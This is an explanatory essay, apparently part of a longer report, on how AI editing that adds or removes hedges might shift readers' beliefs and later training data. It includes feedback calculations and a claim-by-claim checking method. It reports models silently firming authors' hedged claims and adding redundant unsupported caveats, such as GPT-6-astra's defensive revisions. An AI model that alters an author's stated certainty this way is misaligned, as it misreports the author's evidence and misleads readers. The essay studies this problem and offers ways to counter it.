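More confident wording affects the public only if it changes what readers believe. In experiments, people were less inclined to believe answers that contained hedges such as "I'm not sure". Most of these experiments used chatbot answers instead of published text. They also measured only immediate reactions, so they can't show whether readers would adjust if confident wording became normal.

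### Three ways readers could respond

If public writing came to sound more confident while the evidence behind it stayed the same, readers might take the wording at face value and believe claims more strongly than the evidence supports. They might instead learn to discount the wording, so that "shows" came to mean what "suggests" used to mean. Or they might ignore the wording and judge a claim by who published it.

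To see what would be lost with each response, suppose authors in a field choose among four wordings according to how likely a claim is to be true. They then all start using a model that makes every claim sound one step more confident.

| Chance that the claim is true | Author's wording | Wording after the model's edit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | "shows" | "clearly shows" |
| 70% | "suggests" | "shows" |
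| 50% | "may" | "suggests" |
| 30% | "might possibly" | "may" |

At first, readers who see "shows" think the claim has a 90% chance of being true, although only 70% of such claims are now true. If readers gradually learn the new meanings of words like this, their beliefs become accurate again.

An author who writes without the model still uses "may" when her evidence gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. But readers have now learned that "may" goes with a 30% chance, so they doubt the claim more than they should. To convey the 50% chance, she has to write "suggests", adopting the inflated wording herself.

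Discounting works less well when a model edits only some texts. If it edits half of them, a "shows" claim is equally likely to come from an edited text, where it has a 70% chance of being true, or an unedited one, where it has a 90% chance. Readers who settle on 80% are right on average, but they overestimate each edited claim by 10 points and underestimate each unedited claim by 10 points. No single figure is right for both kinds of text. Readers could discount edited texts separately if they knew which they were, but newspapers, for example, rarely disclose that they used AI.

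Readers who ignore wording have to believe every claim from a source equally. If the four kinds of claim are equally common, these readers should be 60% confident in each claim, which is 30 points too low for the best-supported claims and 30 points too high for the weakest. Ignoring wording would also hurt unknown authors, who have no reputation for readers to go by.

When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite whole abstracts, most claims kept their certainty, some became firmer and a few became weaker. Even if models edited every text, readers couldn't correct for such uneven changes by adjusting how much certainty they infer from a given wording.

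People also need feedback to learn how much to discount confident wording. They can check a weather forecast the next day, but someone who reads that a food "reduces" the risk of cancer will seldom find out whether it does.

### How wording changes belief

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested the first response on 304 American adults, who each judged 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions from an online debating forum. Participants rated each statement on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100 (certainly true, or complete agreement), read an AI answer, and then rated the statement again. The answers contained hedges, plain statements or boosters such as "undoubtedly", and gave either a little or a lot of supporting detail.

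On average, beliefs moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points after hedged answers, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after boosted ones. Only plain answers made people significantly more likely to change sides than hedged answers did. Participants moved away from the AI's position 553 times after hedged answers, 429 times after plain ones and 425 times after boosted ones, so hedges also seem to have put some people off.

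Deleting a hedge usually leaves a plain statement, so the easiest edit for models to make is also the one with the largest effect here. But hedged and plain answers differed by only 5 points on a 100-point scale. The earlier calculation suggested that, at most, about 7 in 100 claims on the web have become firmer on balance. If each of those changes had the same effect as replacing a hedged answer with a plain one, people's beliefs would shift by an average of 0.35 points per claim. Most AI edits are also smaller than removing "I'm not sure". Any harm would therefore come mainly from particular important claims, such as whether a treatment works, rather than from a general rise in belief.

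*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) also found that people respond to how sure an answer sounds. The study's 301 participants estimated the chance that a model had answered a question correctly, based only on its explanation. For 179 of them, the researchers varied how sure the model said it was ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' confidence in the answer rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", whether the explanations came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o.

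Longer explanations raised confidence too, but they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right one a higher estimate about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the answer and the model's stated confidence, compared with 50% for guessing. A rewrite might therefore make a claim more convincing just by lengthening the text around it, even if it kept every hedge.

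The researchers compared participants' ratings of the default explanations with ratings of explanations worded to match the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its answer. For example, the matched wording might say "not sure" for an answer the model considered unlikely. With matched wording, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An edit that breaks the link between wording and evidence could therefore make readers' judgments worse, whether it makes the text sound more or less confident.

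### Whether hedges make readers more accurate

A hedge helps readers when it makes them doubt a false claim, but misleads them when the claim is true. The AI was always right on Wu and colleagues' factual questions, so anything that weakened its influence kept people further from the truth. Weakening the AI's influence had the opposite effect in an older experiment because that AI was often wrong.

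In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024). Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the questions. The first group saw answers with no hedges. In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but". The fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could look things up.

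| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half of the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half of the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Of the two groups that saw hedges, only the first-person group differed significantly from the group that saw none. Kim and colleagues attribute the first-person group's higher accuracy to people relying less on the AI's wrong answers. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, the same doubt could have made people less accurate, unless it led them to check the answers.

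Impersonal hedges are closer to those in published writing, and people did react to them. Participants who saw these hedges agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the unhedged ones. The second figure was slightly higher than in the group that saw no hedges. Hedging some answers may have made the rest look more reliable, which would explain why the overall effect was small. If so, removing hedges from a magazine's weaker claims could also make its stronger claims a little less convincing, because readers would no longer see the contrast.

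The results are mixed for the third response, in which readers rely on the source instead of the wording. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. A hedge can thus prompt people to check other sources, and they may check less often if a rewrite removes it.

The participants who saw first-person hedges answered more questions correctly than those who saw no hedges, but they also rated their willingness to use the system lower, at 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25. A publication that is honest about its doubts might likewise lose readers. But willingness didn't fall in the group that saw impersonal hedges, so "the evidence is unclear" may put off fewer readers than "I'm not sure".

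AI rewriting may leave readers fewer stylistic clues about a text's source. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research by Sourati and colleagues in which three older models rewrote thousands of texts. The rewriting reduced variation in writing complexity by 21 to 50% and made software that guesses authors' personal characteristics from their writing six percentage points less accurate. The research didn't test human readers, who can often see the name of the author or publication anyway.

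### From chatbot answers to published text

The experiments by Wu, Steyvers and Kim, each with colleagues, all tested answers from an AI system. A chatbot's "I'm not sure" describes its own knowledge, unlike an author's "may", and readers of an article can also consider its publisher, the author's expertise and the surrounding argument. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 94% of participants had at least moderate trust in AI, and they might respond differently to a newspaper. Hedges probably lower belief in published claims too, because people used them with one another long before chatbots existed, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

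An immediate change on a slider may not last. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) says that people have let an AI system form a belief only if the belief depends on what the system wrote, they reason or act on the belief, and it continues to guide them later. In one example, a chatbot sends a newcomer to Cambridge to Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see herself as part of a "posh" group, although her own values might have led her to a cheaper shop.

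Guingrich and colleagues offer a conceptual argument without an experiment, and Wu and colleagues' experiment found that boosters moved beliefs less than plain statements did. Belem and colleagues overstate these findings when they cite both works as evidence that more confident model outputs change beliefs more.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* tested text closer to published writing, though it looked at added caveats instead of missing hedges. Four PhD students in computer science each read 20 paragraphs that GPT-6-astra had revised from research papers. Ten were only polished, and ten were revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns, which usually meant adding caveats. The students didn't know where the texts came from.

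Readers rated the authors' certainty at 3.38 for the reviewer versions and 4.35 for the polished ones on a five-point scale. They also found the reviewer versions harder to understand, rating the effort required at 3.60 compared with 2.55 on a seven-point scale. The main claim was only slightly harder to identify, with ease rated at 5.78 compared with 6.10.

Some of that loss of certainty was probably justified, because many of GPT-6-astra's retractions corrected overstated claims. But most of the added caveats that other students checked were redundant, so they could also have made readers doubt the authors more without teaching them much more about the evidence.

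Four PhD students are far too few to represent readers in general, and they are more used to careful academic prose than most people. The two versions differed in more than their caveats, so other changes may have affected the ratings. The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to detect a loss of understanding. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* also measured how certain the authors seemed, not how much the students believed them.

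### How strong words lose their force

The history of English gives some reason to expect that readers will discount confident wording. "Very" once meant "truly", "awfully" described something that inspired awe, and "terribly" described something that caused terror. People used these words for emphasis in so many ordinary situations that each now means little more than "to a high degree". Linguists call this loss of meaning bleaching, and it leads speakers to look for new words that still sound strong.

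Boosters such as "clearly" and "undoubtedly" could lose force in the same way if models added them to ordinary claims. "Shows" might not, because it also indicates what kind of support a claim has, while "very" only adds emphasis. Such bleaching can take much longer than the few years since ChatGPT's release. In the meantime, readers who still relied on the old meanings would trust those claims too much.

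To find out whether readers have begun to discount confident wording, researchers would have to measure how people interpret the same phrases year after year. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) is one possible starting point. In its baseline experiment, 94 people assigned numbers to 14 phrases such as "almost certain" and "unlikely". The phrases appeared in statements that participants couldn't verify, so that their own knowledge would not affect the numbers. The results agreed with earlier studies, including one from 1986, and put the phrases in a consistent order.

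This agreement suggests that the relative strength of such phrases is fairly stable, but readers could come to take them all as less certain without changing their order. For example, they could lower "almost certain" from 95% to 85% and "likely" from 75% to 65%. The experiment also ran only once, within two years of ChatGPT's release, and it tested phrases that express a probability, not verbs like "shows". The experiments on chatbot answers didn't follow readers over time either.

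A second starting point could be the experiment in which Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on an answer, rather than what probability they assigned to it. People relied on an answer 88% of the time when it began with "I'm sure it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% of the time with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If readers later learned to discount confident wording, a repeat of the experiment should find that they rely less on answers beginning with "I'm sure it's". Researchers would need to rule out other causes, though, since people might also rely on chatbots more as the models become more accurate.

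### Picking up words from AI

A shift in norms would last longer if people began to write more confidently without a model's help. There is good evidence that people pick up some of a model's vocabulary. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) searches podcasts for words that ChatGPT favors, because people in an unscripted conversation can't paste in a model's text. The revised analysis covers 824,634 episodes that a classifier identified as spontaneous speech.

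Researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the trends of other words that had followed the same path before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate. In education and business podcasts it was about 30% above, although the education result narrowly missed statistical significance. Sports podcasts showed a slight decline.

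After rising, the use of "delve" began to fall in 2024, as it did in research abstracts. By the end of the data, its use in science and technology podcasts was 15% below the estimate. Other words that ChatGPT favors, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common than expected.

Yakura and colleagues also tested in an experiment whether talking to a chatbot can change people's word choices. They had 496 people play 12 rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly favored one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. The participants used the chatbot's favored word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Since the researchers randomly chose which synonym each person saw, the chatbot must have caused the difference.

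People can adopt a chatbot's vocabulary and keep their own hedges, as in "We may need to delve into this further." They lose nothing by copying a chatbot's word for a mug, because the word they choose doesn't change the object. But replacing "may" with "shows" changes the claim, and a speaker who knows the evidence is weak has a reason not to do it.

Writers could also pick up a more confident tone without copying particular words. A scientist who reads mostly unhedged statements might start to leave out her own hedges, and counting the words that AI favors would not detect that change.

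A variation on the picture game could test for this directly. The chatbot would use "definitely" when describing blurry pictures to half of the participants and "possibly" with the rest. Everyone would then describe new blurry pictures alone. If the first group used fewer hedges than the second for equally blurry pictures, it would have picked up the chatbot's confident wording.

Such a habit might also be harder to reverse than the use of "delve". People could avoid "delve" once they knew it was typical of ChatGPT, but when "may" is left out, there is no word for them to notice.

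## Tracing the effect into future training data

A change in tone could outlast the models that caused it if later models learned it from the web and reproduced it when editing new pages. Under simple assumptions, this feedback makes a rise in confidence about 50% larger. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that edits a draft starts from the author's wording and developers adjust a model's tone after training it on web text.

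### From a web page to a training collection

The loop begins when an author publishes a page that a model has edited and Common Crawl archives a copy. Developers filter the archive and decide how much weight to give each source. A new model learns from what remains, and people use it to edit their next pages. Hubarava and Ineichen describe the same loop in science, where published papers shape both how later authors write and what later models learn.

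*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) says Common Crawl has over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion each month, and describes it as the foundation for training most language models. Developers generally use a filtered version because the raw archive is full of duplicates, leftover code and unwanted material such as hate speech.

FineWeb, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), was built with such filters. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb's makers blocked adult sites, kept pages that a classifier scored as English, and removed pages with too much repetition or too many short or unpunctuated lines. None of these steps checks for AI writing, so an AI-edited article in complete sentences should pass easily, whether or not the model removed its hedges.

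Nonsense sometimes passes the filters used to build training datasets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of automatically generated text. Common Crawl captured 53 pages from one such maze in 2025, and one of them ended up in FineWeb. The page describes something that "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", yet the language filter scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. In a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3% of the archived maze pages passed. The filters therefore remove most text of this kind, but a polished article has few of the surface faults they screen for.

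Some filters also rely on a model's ratings. To create FineWeb-Edu, a classifier trained on ratings by Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct selected educational pages from FineWeb. It kept 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb. If Llama rated confident prose higher, the filter would make the training text more confident even if no AI had edited any of it.

Developers also put AI text into training collections on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests prompts that make a model rephrase web pages in formats such as tutorials. One combination of prompt and model produced more than 10 million documents. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a training recipe that uses only synthetic text. Deliberate rewriting could affect later models more than the AI text already on the web does. Web authors use many models and prompts, whose biases may partly cancel out,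 but a developer can apply one prompt to millions of pages. A prompt that tends to remove "may" would then do so throughout the collection.

Outsiders can't measure how much AI-generated text the leading models were trained on. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes proprietary models as the least transparent and notes that few projects release all their data. Even Meta, which lets people download Llama 3, has not published the text used to train the model.

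### A simple feedback model

A short calculation shows how much this loop could add. Let h be the average certainty of human writing on a scale from 0 to 1, s the share of text that models edit, and b the amount that each edit adds. Suppose unedited text always stays at h, while edited text comes out at the current average plus b, because models have learned that average from the web. Then:

next average = (1 − s) × h + s × (current average + b)

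The average stops changing when the next one equals the current one, which happens at:

settled average = h + sb / (1 − s)

If h = 0.60, s = 0.35 and b = 0.10, the first round of edits raises the average by 0.35 × 0.10, to 0.635. The next models start from 0.635 instead of 0.60, so their edits raise the average to 0.647. The average reaches 0.652 in the third round and settles at about 0.654. The total rise is 0.054, compared with 0.035 if every model had started from the original human level. If edits lowered certainty by 0.10 instead, the average would fall by the same 0.054.

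The rise levels off because the unedited 65% of new text stays at 0.60 in every round, which pulls the average down. If models edited all new text, the average would rise by 0.10 each round until it reached the top of the scale.

This anchor weakens if people who write without AI also adjust to what they read. Suppose they move a fraction f of the way from h to the current average. The settled rise is then:

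rise = sb / ((1 − s) × (1 − f))

With f = 0.5, the rise doubles to 0.108. With f = 1, unassisted writers copy the average completely, so the average climbs by 0.035 every round without leveling off. The table shows the rise for three shares of edited text, with b at 0.10. The shares match earlier estimates for all English web pages, dated pages published after ChatGPT's release, and biomedical abstracts in December 2025.

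| Share edited | No feedback | Models follow the average | Unassisted writers also go halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| 35% | 0.035 | 0.054 | 0.108 |
| 68% | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.425 |

Feedback hardly matters when the share is small, but it triples the rise when the share is 68%.

People adopt some of the words that models favor, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites evidence of this in academic talks and podcasts. But copying a model's certainty would change what a writer claims, so f seems unlikely to be close to 1.

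### Checking the assumptions

The calculation assumes that models learn how certain to sound from their training text. There is some evidence that they learn comparable habits. *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that a classifier could distinguish text from several similar web collections, including FineWeb, because their filters had left slight differences in vocabulary, formatting and content. It could also identify which collection a model was trained on from random text the model produced. Expressed certainty could carry over in the same way, although the classifier did not measure it separately.

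A model that edits a draft, however, doesn't start from the average of the web. If the author wrote "may cause", the model sees "may cause", whatever it learned from other pages. Let p be how far the model pulls a draft towards the web average before adding b. The rise becomes:

rise = sb / (1 − sp)

When p is 1, the rise is the original 0.054. When p is 0.5, it is 0.042, and when p is 0, it is 0.035, the same as without feedback. Articles that a model writes from scratch are closer to p = 1 because there is no draft to start from, while light editing is closer to p = 0.

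The value of b is also on the high side. The earlier calculation of the expected shift used a net increase of about 8 to 21 firmer claims per 100. If each of those claims gained 0.25 on the scale, which is a guess, b would be between 0.02 and 0.05, and the settled rise at a 35% share would be only 0.01 to 0.03.

The right share depends on which pages developers collect. A developer who trains on the whole archive uses the existing stock of web text, in which Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of English pages. A developer who favors recent pages would get a higher share. The stock also changes slowly because old pages written by people stay in the archive, so several generations of models might pass before the average came close to its settled level.

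### What repeated rewriting does to a text

The model also assumes that every edit adds the same amount, however confident the text already is. That can't be right near the top of the scale, because in the table's most extreme case, an average that started at 0.60 would end up above 1.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, found a different pattern. They had six models pass texts along chains of 50 steps, like children whispering a message around a circle. At each step, the model rephrased the text, took inspiration from it to write a new one, or continued it. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were, then fitted a line relating each measure at the end of a chain to its value at the start:

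final value = I + m × initial value

I and m are estimated from the chains. If the text went through the same process repeatedly, it would approach I / (1 − m) from any starting point, as long as m is between −1 and 1. The feedback model has the same form, with s in place of m.

In every combination of model, task and measure, the fitted line implied a value on which the texts would converge, but how strongly they moved towards it varied a lot. Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero, whereas the spread of positive and negative texts stayed much the same when models only rephrased them. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer. Convergence was weakest when models rephrased a text and strongest when they continued it, which suggests that an ordinary request to polish a draft allows less drift than an open-ended request.

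If certainty behaved this way, the feedback would be smaller. Suppose a model moves every text halfway towards 0.80. Its first edit to a text at 0.60 adds 0.10, as before, but its second adds only 0.05. With a 35% share, the average settles at about 0.642 instead of 0.654. The average could never pass 0.80, even if models edited every page and all unassisted writers copied the average.

Newer models may stop changing a text after fewer revisions. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), Wu, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each and told it to preserve every claim. With randomness turned off, the first revision changed the equivalent of 5.9% of the characters and the tenth changed 0.03%. On average, the text stopped changing after 2.6 revisions.

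Certainty could still have changed. In an abstract of 1,200 characters, 5.9% is about 70 characters, and changing "may cause" to "causes" takes five. A Gemini model gave the revised abstracts full marks for technical fidelity, but the researchers didn't ask it to compare how certain the claims sounded. Belem and colleagues measured certainty over repeated paraphrases, and found that it levelled off after the first paraphrase in science but kept rising in radiology.

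Some texts never settle on a single wording when models rewrite them repeatedly. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) summarizes research in which repeated paraphrases often ended up alternating between two versions. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models chose words partly at random, some texts kept changing while others began to repeat a short cycle of versions.

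Facts can drift for much longer than style. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, followed by an explosion. When Llama 3.1 8B translated news, factual accuracy fell about 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French. Tighter prompts and less randomness reduced the drift. The experiment shows that a text can read smoothly even when its content is far from the original, though few texts are translated this many times in practice.

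### Why model collapse is a different problem

The models in these experiments did not learn from the rewritten texts. In research on model collapse, each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output. Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023 and 2024 how that output can narrow towards the most likely wording while rarer kinds of text disappear.

Later work shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether developers keep human text in the training data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that collapse is unavoidable if synthetic data replaces all real data in every generation. Keeping even 1% real data changes that result. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of large-scale training on synthetic text didn't necessarily make a model worse, though textbook-style synthetic text produced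 some signs of collapse.

*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a bleaker theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with the more hopeful findings, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. The review also notes that researchers have used "model collapse" to mean several different failures.

Each of these failures is different from a shift in average confidence. Suppose half of all claims have a certainty of 0.3 and half have 0.9, for an average of 0.6. If every claim moved to 0.6, the average would stay the same, but readers could no longer tell strong evidence from weak. Conversely, adding 0.05 to every claim's certainty would raise the average without reducing variety.

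Collapse could still move the average if the rarer wording is mostly at one end of the scale. If 80% of claims are plain statements at 0.8 and 20% are hedged ones at 0.3, the average is 0.7. If the hedged claims disappeared because they were rare, the average would rise to 0.8. Even a text collection with enough human writing to prevent this could come to sound more confident through ordinary editing.

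### Training text or post-training

The feedback model leaves out developers' influence on a model's tone, but post-training may affect tone more than web text does. In the older models that Zhou and colleagues compared, boosters outnumbered hedges only after training on human ratings. Training the models to follow instructions did not cause this change alone.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) finds that post-training also produces much of the style that AI detectors recognize. The researchers had versions of each model from before and after post-training continue the openings of human texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and opinion pieces. They kept only continuations of about the same length as the original. Pangram flagged 9.2% of the continuations from before post-training and 98.5%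 of those from after it. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%, respectively.

If models had picked up this style mainly from AI text on the web, they should have shown it before post-training too. But some of the models, such as Llama 3.1, date from 2024, when the web contained less AI text. Models trained on today's web might show more of the style before post-training.

Research on individual words suggests the same. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) found no evidence that training data explained the overuse of certain words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) then had two versions of a small Llama model, one with post-training and one without, complete almost 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020. The post-trained version used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the other.

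They also asked people to choose between pairs of AI-written abstracts of similar length and content. In 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. Such a slight preference would be hard to notice in any one rater, but training a model on many ratings can make it use those words habitually.

Some of the favored words don't make text sound more confident. "Generalizability" rose from 2.4 to 78.5 uses per million words, and authors often use it to caution that a result might not apply elsewhere. Post-training may therefore have taught the model to add some caveats, even if human raters tend to dislike hedges.

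These comparisons suggest that a developer can change a model's tone without waiting for the web to change, though none of them measured certainty when a model edits someone else's draft. The developer of the GPT models has probably done this already. When preparing paragraphs for peer review, GPT-6-astra added almost seven times as many unsupported caveats as GPT-5.4. The web could hardly have changed enough between those versions to explain the increase, although the developer may have changed the training text as well as post-training.

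Developers have several ways to make such changes on purpose. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes training in which a model gains one point for a correct answer, gets zero for "I don't know" and loses λ points for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance q of being right, answering is worthwhile only when:

q > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 100, only when it is more than 99% sure. This penalty affects when a model admits ignorance, not whether it keeps an author's "may" when rewriting, but a similar penalty could apply to edits that change the certainty of a claim.

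Another option is to correct the reward models, which score answers during post-training. Fein and colleagues identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones, then removed it. After that, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they ranked the correct answer first, and hedged answers higher where they didn't. This is much better calibrated than penalizing phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" on every question.

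Corrections can also have side effects. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to stop them favoring long answers, penalized long answers instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a penalty for length would also remove hedges, because hedges add words. The study did not test this directly, but a developer who only wanted shorter answers could also make them sound more confident.

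If post-training fully determined the tone, models would no longer start from the web average, and the rise in the example would be 0.035 instead of 0.054. The rise would also be easier to reverse. If the next version lowered certainty by 0.05 per edit and people used it for the same 35% of text, new writing would fall to about 0.02 below the original human level. Pages already published would keep their firmer wording, but the newest model would be unlikely to reproduce it.

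Web text could still influence post-training indirectly. Raters judge answers against the writing they are used to, so if public text became more confident, a hedged answer might seem even weaker to them.

### Learning from abstracts

The choice of training text can make a model overconfident even if AI has edited none of it. Developers can often read a paper's abstract for free but must pay for the full text, and authors may state a result more firmly in the abstract than in the discussion, where they explain its limits.

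In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Mike Thelwall tested whether a model would detect such a difference. He gave full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model identified each article's main result and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. 14,149 articles had all three ratings.

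In six of the journals, covering subjects such as healthcare, electronics and agronomy, claims were weakest in the discussion. They were strongest in the abstract in some of these journals and in the conclusion in others. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections had similar ratings.

Thelwall concludes that a model with access only to abstracts may express findings with too much certainty. His experiment makes this plausible but doesn't demonstrate it, because he didn't train any model on abstracts. All the articles came from one publisher, MDPI, and a single model rated them. That model also received the whole article each time, so an expectation that abstracts sound firmer may have influenced its ratings.

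Hedges missing from an abstract could also affect how a model edits. If it learned from abstracts that authors usually state their main result without hedging, it might remove the hedge from a cautious sentence in a draft because such sentences seemed unusual. Full papers would give it more examples of authors explaining their doubts, which is one reason Thelwall favors open-access licenses that allow AI processing.

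## Keeping an author's confidence intact

Authors don't have to wait for developers to adjust a model's tone. An author has the original draft and knows the evidence behind each claim, so she can find and reverse changes in certainty herself. Telling the model to preserve certainty helps, but it isn't reliable enough to replace her own check.

### Checking an edit claim by claim

An author or editor can check a model's edit in four steps:

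1. Before using the model, mark each main claim in the draft with its hedges and boosters, and note the evidence for it.
2. Ask for the narrowest edit that would fix the problem.
3. Find each marked claim in the model's version and compare its strength with the original.
4. Restore the original strength, or write down the evidence that justifies the change.

The first step matters because a sentence that has lost its "may" still reads well. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical and dental notes, points out that omissions are hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. With a list of claims, the author knows where to look.

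For the second step, *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) cites evidence that a prompt's wording can determine whether GPT models make minimal corrections or rewrite for fluency. Its own prompts list the types of error to correct, which narrows the task further. An author could write "Correct spelling, punctuation and verb agreement, and change nothing else." Asking for a "compelling" paper, or one that answers reviewers' concerns, invites much larger changes. Even a narrow request can fail, though, and one grammar edit dropped a student's "perhaps".

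*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) suggests having a model correct the same text several times and keeping only the edits that recur. This should remove accidental changes, but it won't remove changes the model makes most of the time. If a model deletes "may" in eight runs out of ten, the vote will keep the deletion.

The comparison in the third step is easier when each edit stands alone. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, found that models often scatter edits through a text and noticeably change its meaning, while people tend to make self-contained edits that preserve it. They trained a model to suggest changes sentence by sentence, so an author can accept or reject each one. An author using an ordinary chatbot can at least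 see every change with a word processor's compare function. After several rounds of editing, she should compare the result with her first draft, because a hedge can weaken a little in each round.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has studied 12 schools that moved the start of the day an hour later. Her draft reads:

> A later school start may raise exam marks. Pupils slept 34 minutes longer after the change. The later start clearly improved their mood.

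She asks a model to make the paragraph flow better and gets this:

> A later school start raises exam marks. Pupils slept 34 minutes longer after the change, although differences between schools could explain this. The later start may also have improved their mood.

A real edit would rarely contain so many changes in three sentences, but she would handle each one in the same way.

| Claim | Change | Her evidence | Decision |
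|---|---|---|---|
| Exam marks | "may raise" became "raises" | Marks rose in seven schools and fell in five | Restore "may" |
| Sleep | The model added a caveat about differences between schools | She measured the same pupils before and after | Delete the caveat |
| Mood | "clearly improved" became "may also have improved" | Only a fifth of the pupils answered the mood survey | Keep the change |

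The main problem is that the model made the draft's most important claim firmer. Counting hedges would have missed this, because the model's version has two hedges to the draft's one and so looks more cautious overall.

The model had no access to the survey, so its correction about mood was a lucky guess. For this reason, *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* advises authors to check a model's caveats against their own evidence. It also warns against choosing between revisions by their AI review scores without the same check. An AI reviewer might well prefer the version with the mistaken caveat about schools.

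### How far instructions help

Belem and colleagues tested whether better prompts could prevent these changes. They added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings. The instructions were to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, certainty distortion (the share of rewrites that a judge model rated as more or less certain than the source) fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions.

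With the earlier rough correction for the judge's errors, the figure for paraphrases would fall from about 46% to 33%. The paraphrase prompt also still prohibited copying phrases from the source. The same instructions might work better for an author who asks for a light edit, but the experiment didn't test this.

The first two instructions reduced the share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the source about as much as the share that sounded less certain. The third mainly reduced the share that sounded more certain. Across all three, the share that sounded more certain fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the share that sounded less certain fell from 23.9% to 20.7%. The two shares were then almost equal, but about 40% of the paraphrases still differed from the source in certainty.

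A balanced average can hide many individual errors. Suppose each change moved a claim by 0.2 on a certainty scale from 0 to 1, which is a guess. Then:

average change = (0.194 − 0.207) × 0.2 = −0.003

average size of change = (0.194 + 0.207) × 0.2 = 0.080

The first figure is almost zero, so the average level of confidence in public writing would hardly change. But individual claims could still mislead readers. If a rewrite of a medicine leaflet changes "may cause drowsiness" to "causes drowsiness" and "causes liver damage at high doses" to "may cause liver damage at high doses", the two errors cancel in the average, but a patient could underestimate the danger of taking too much.

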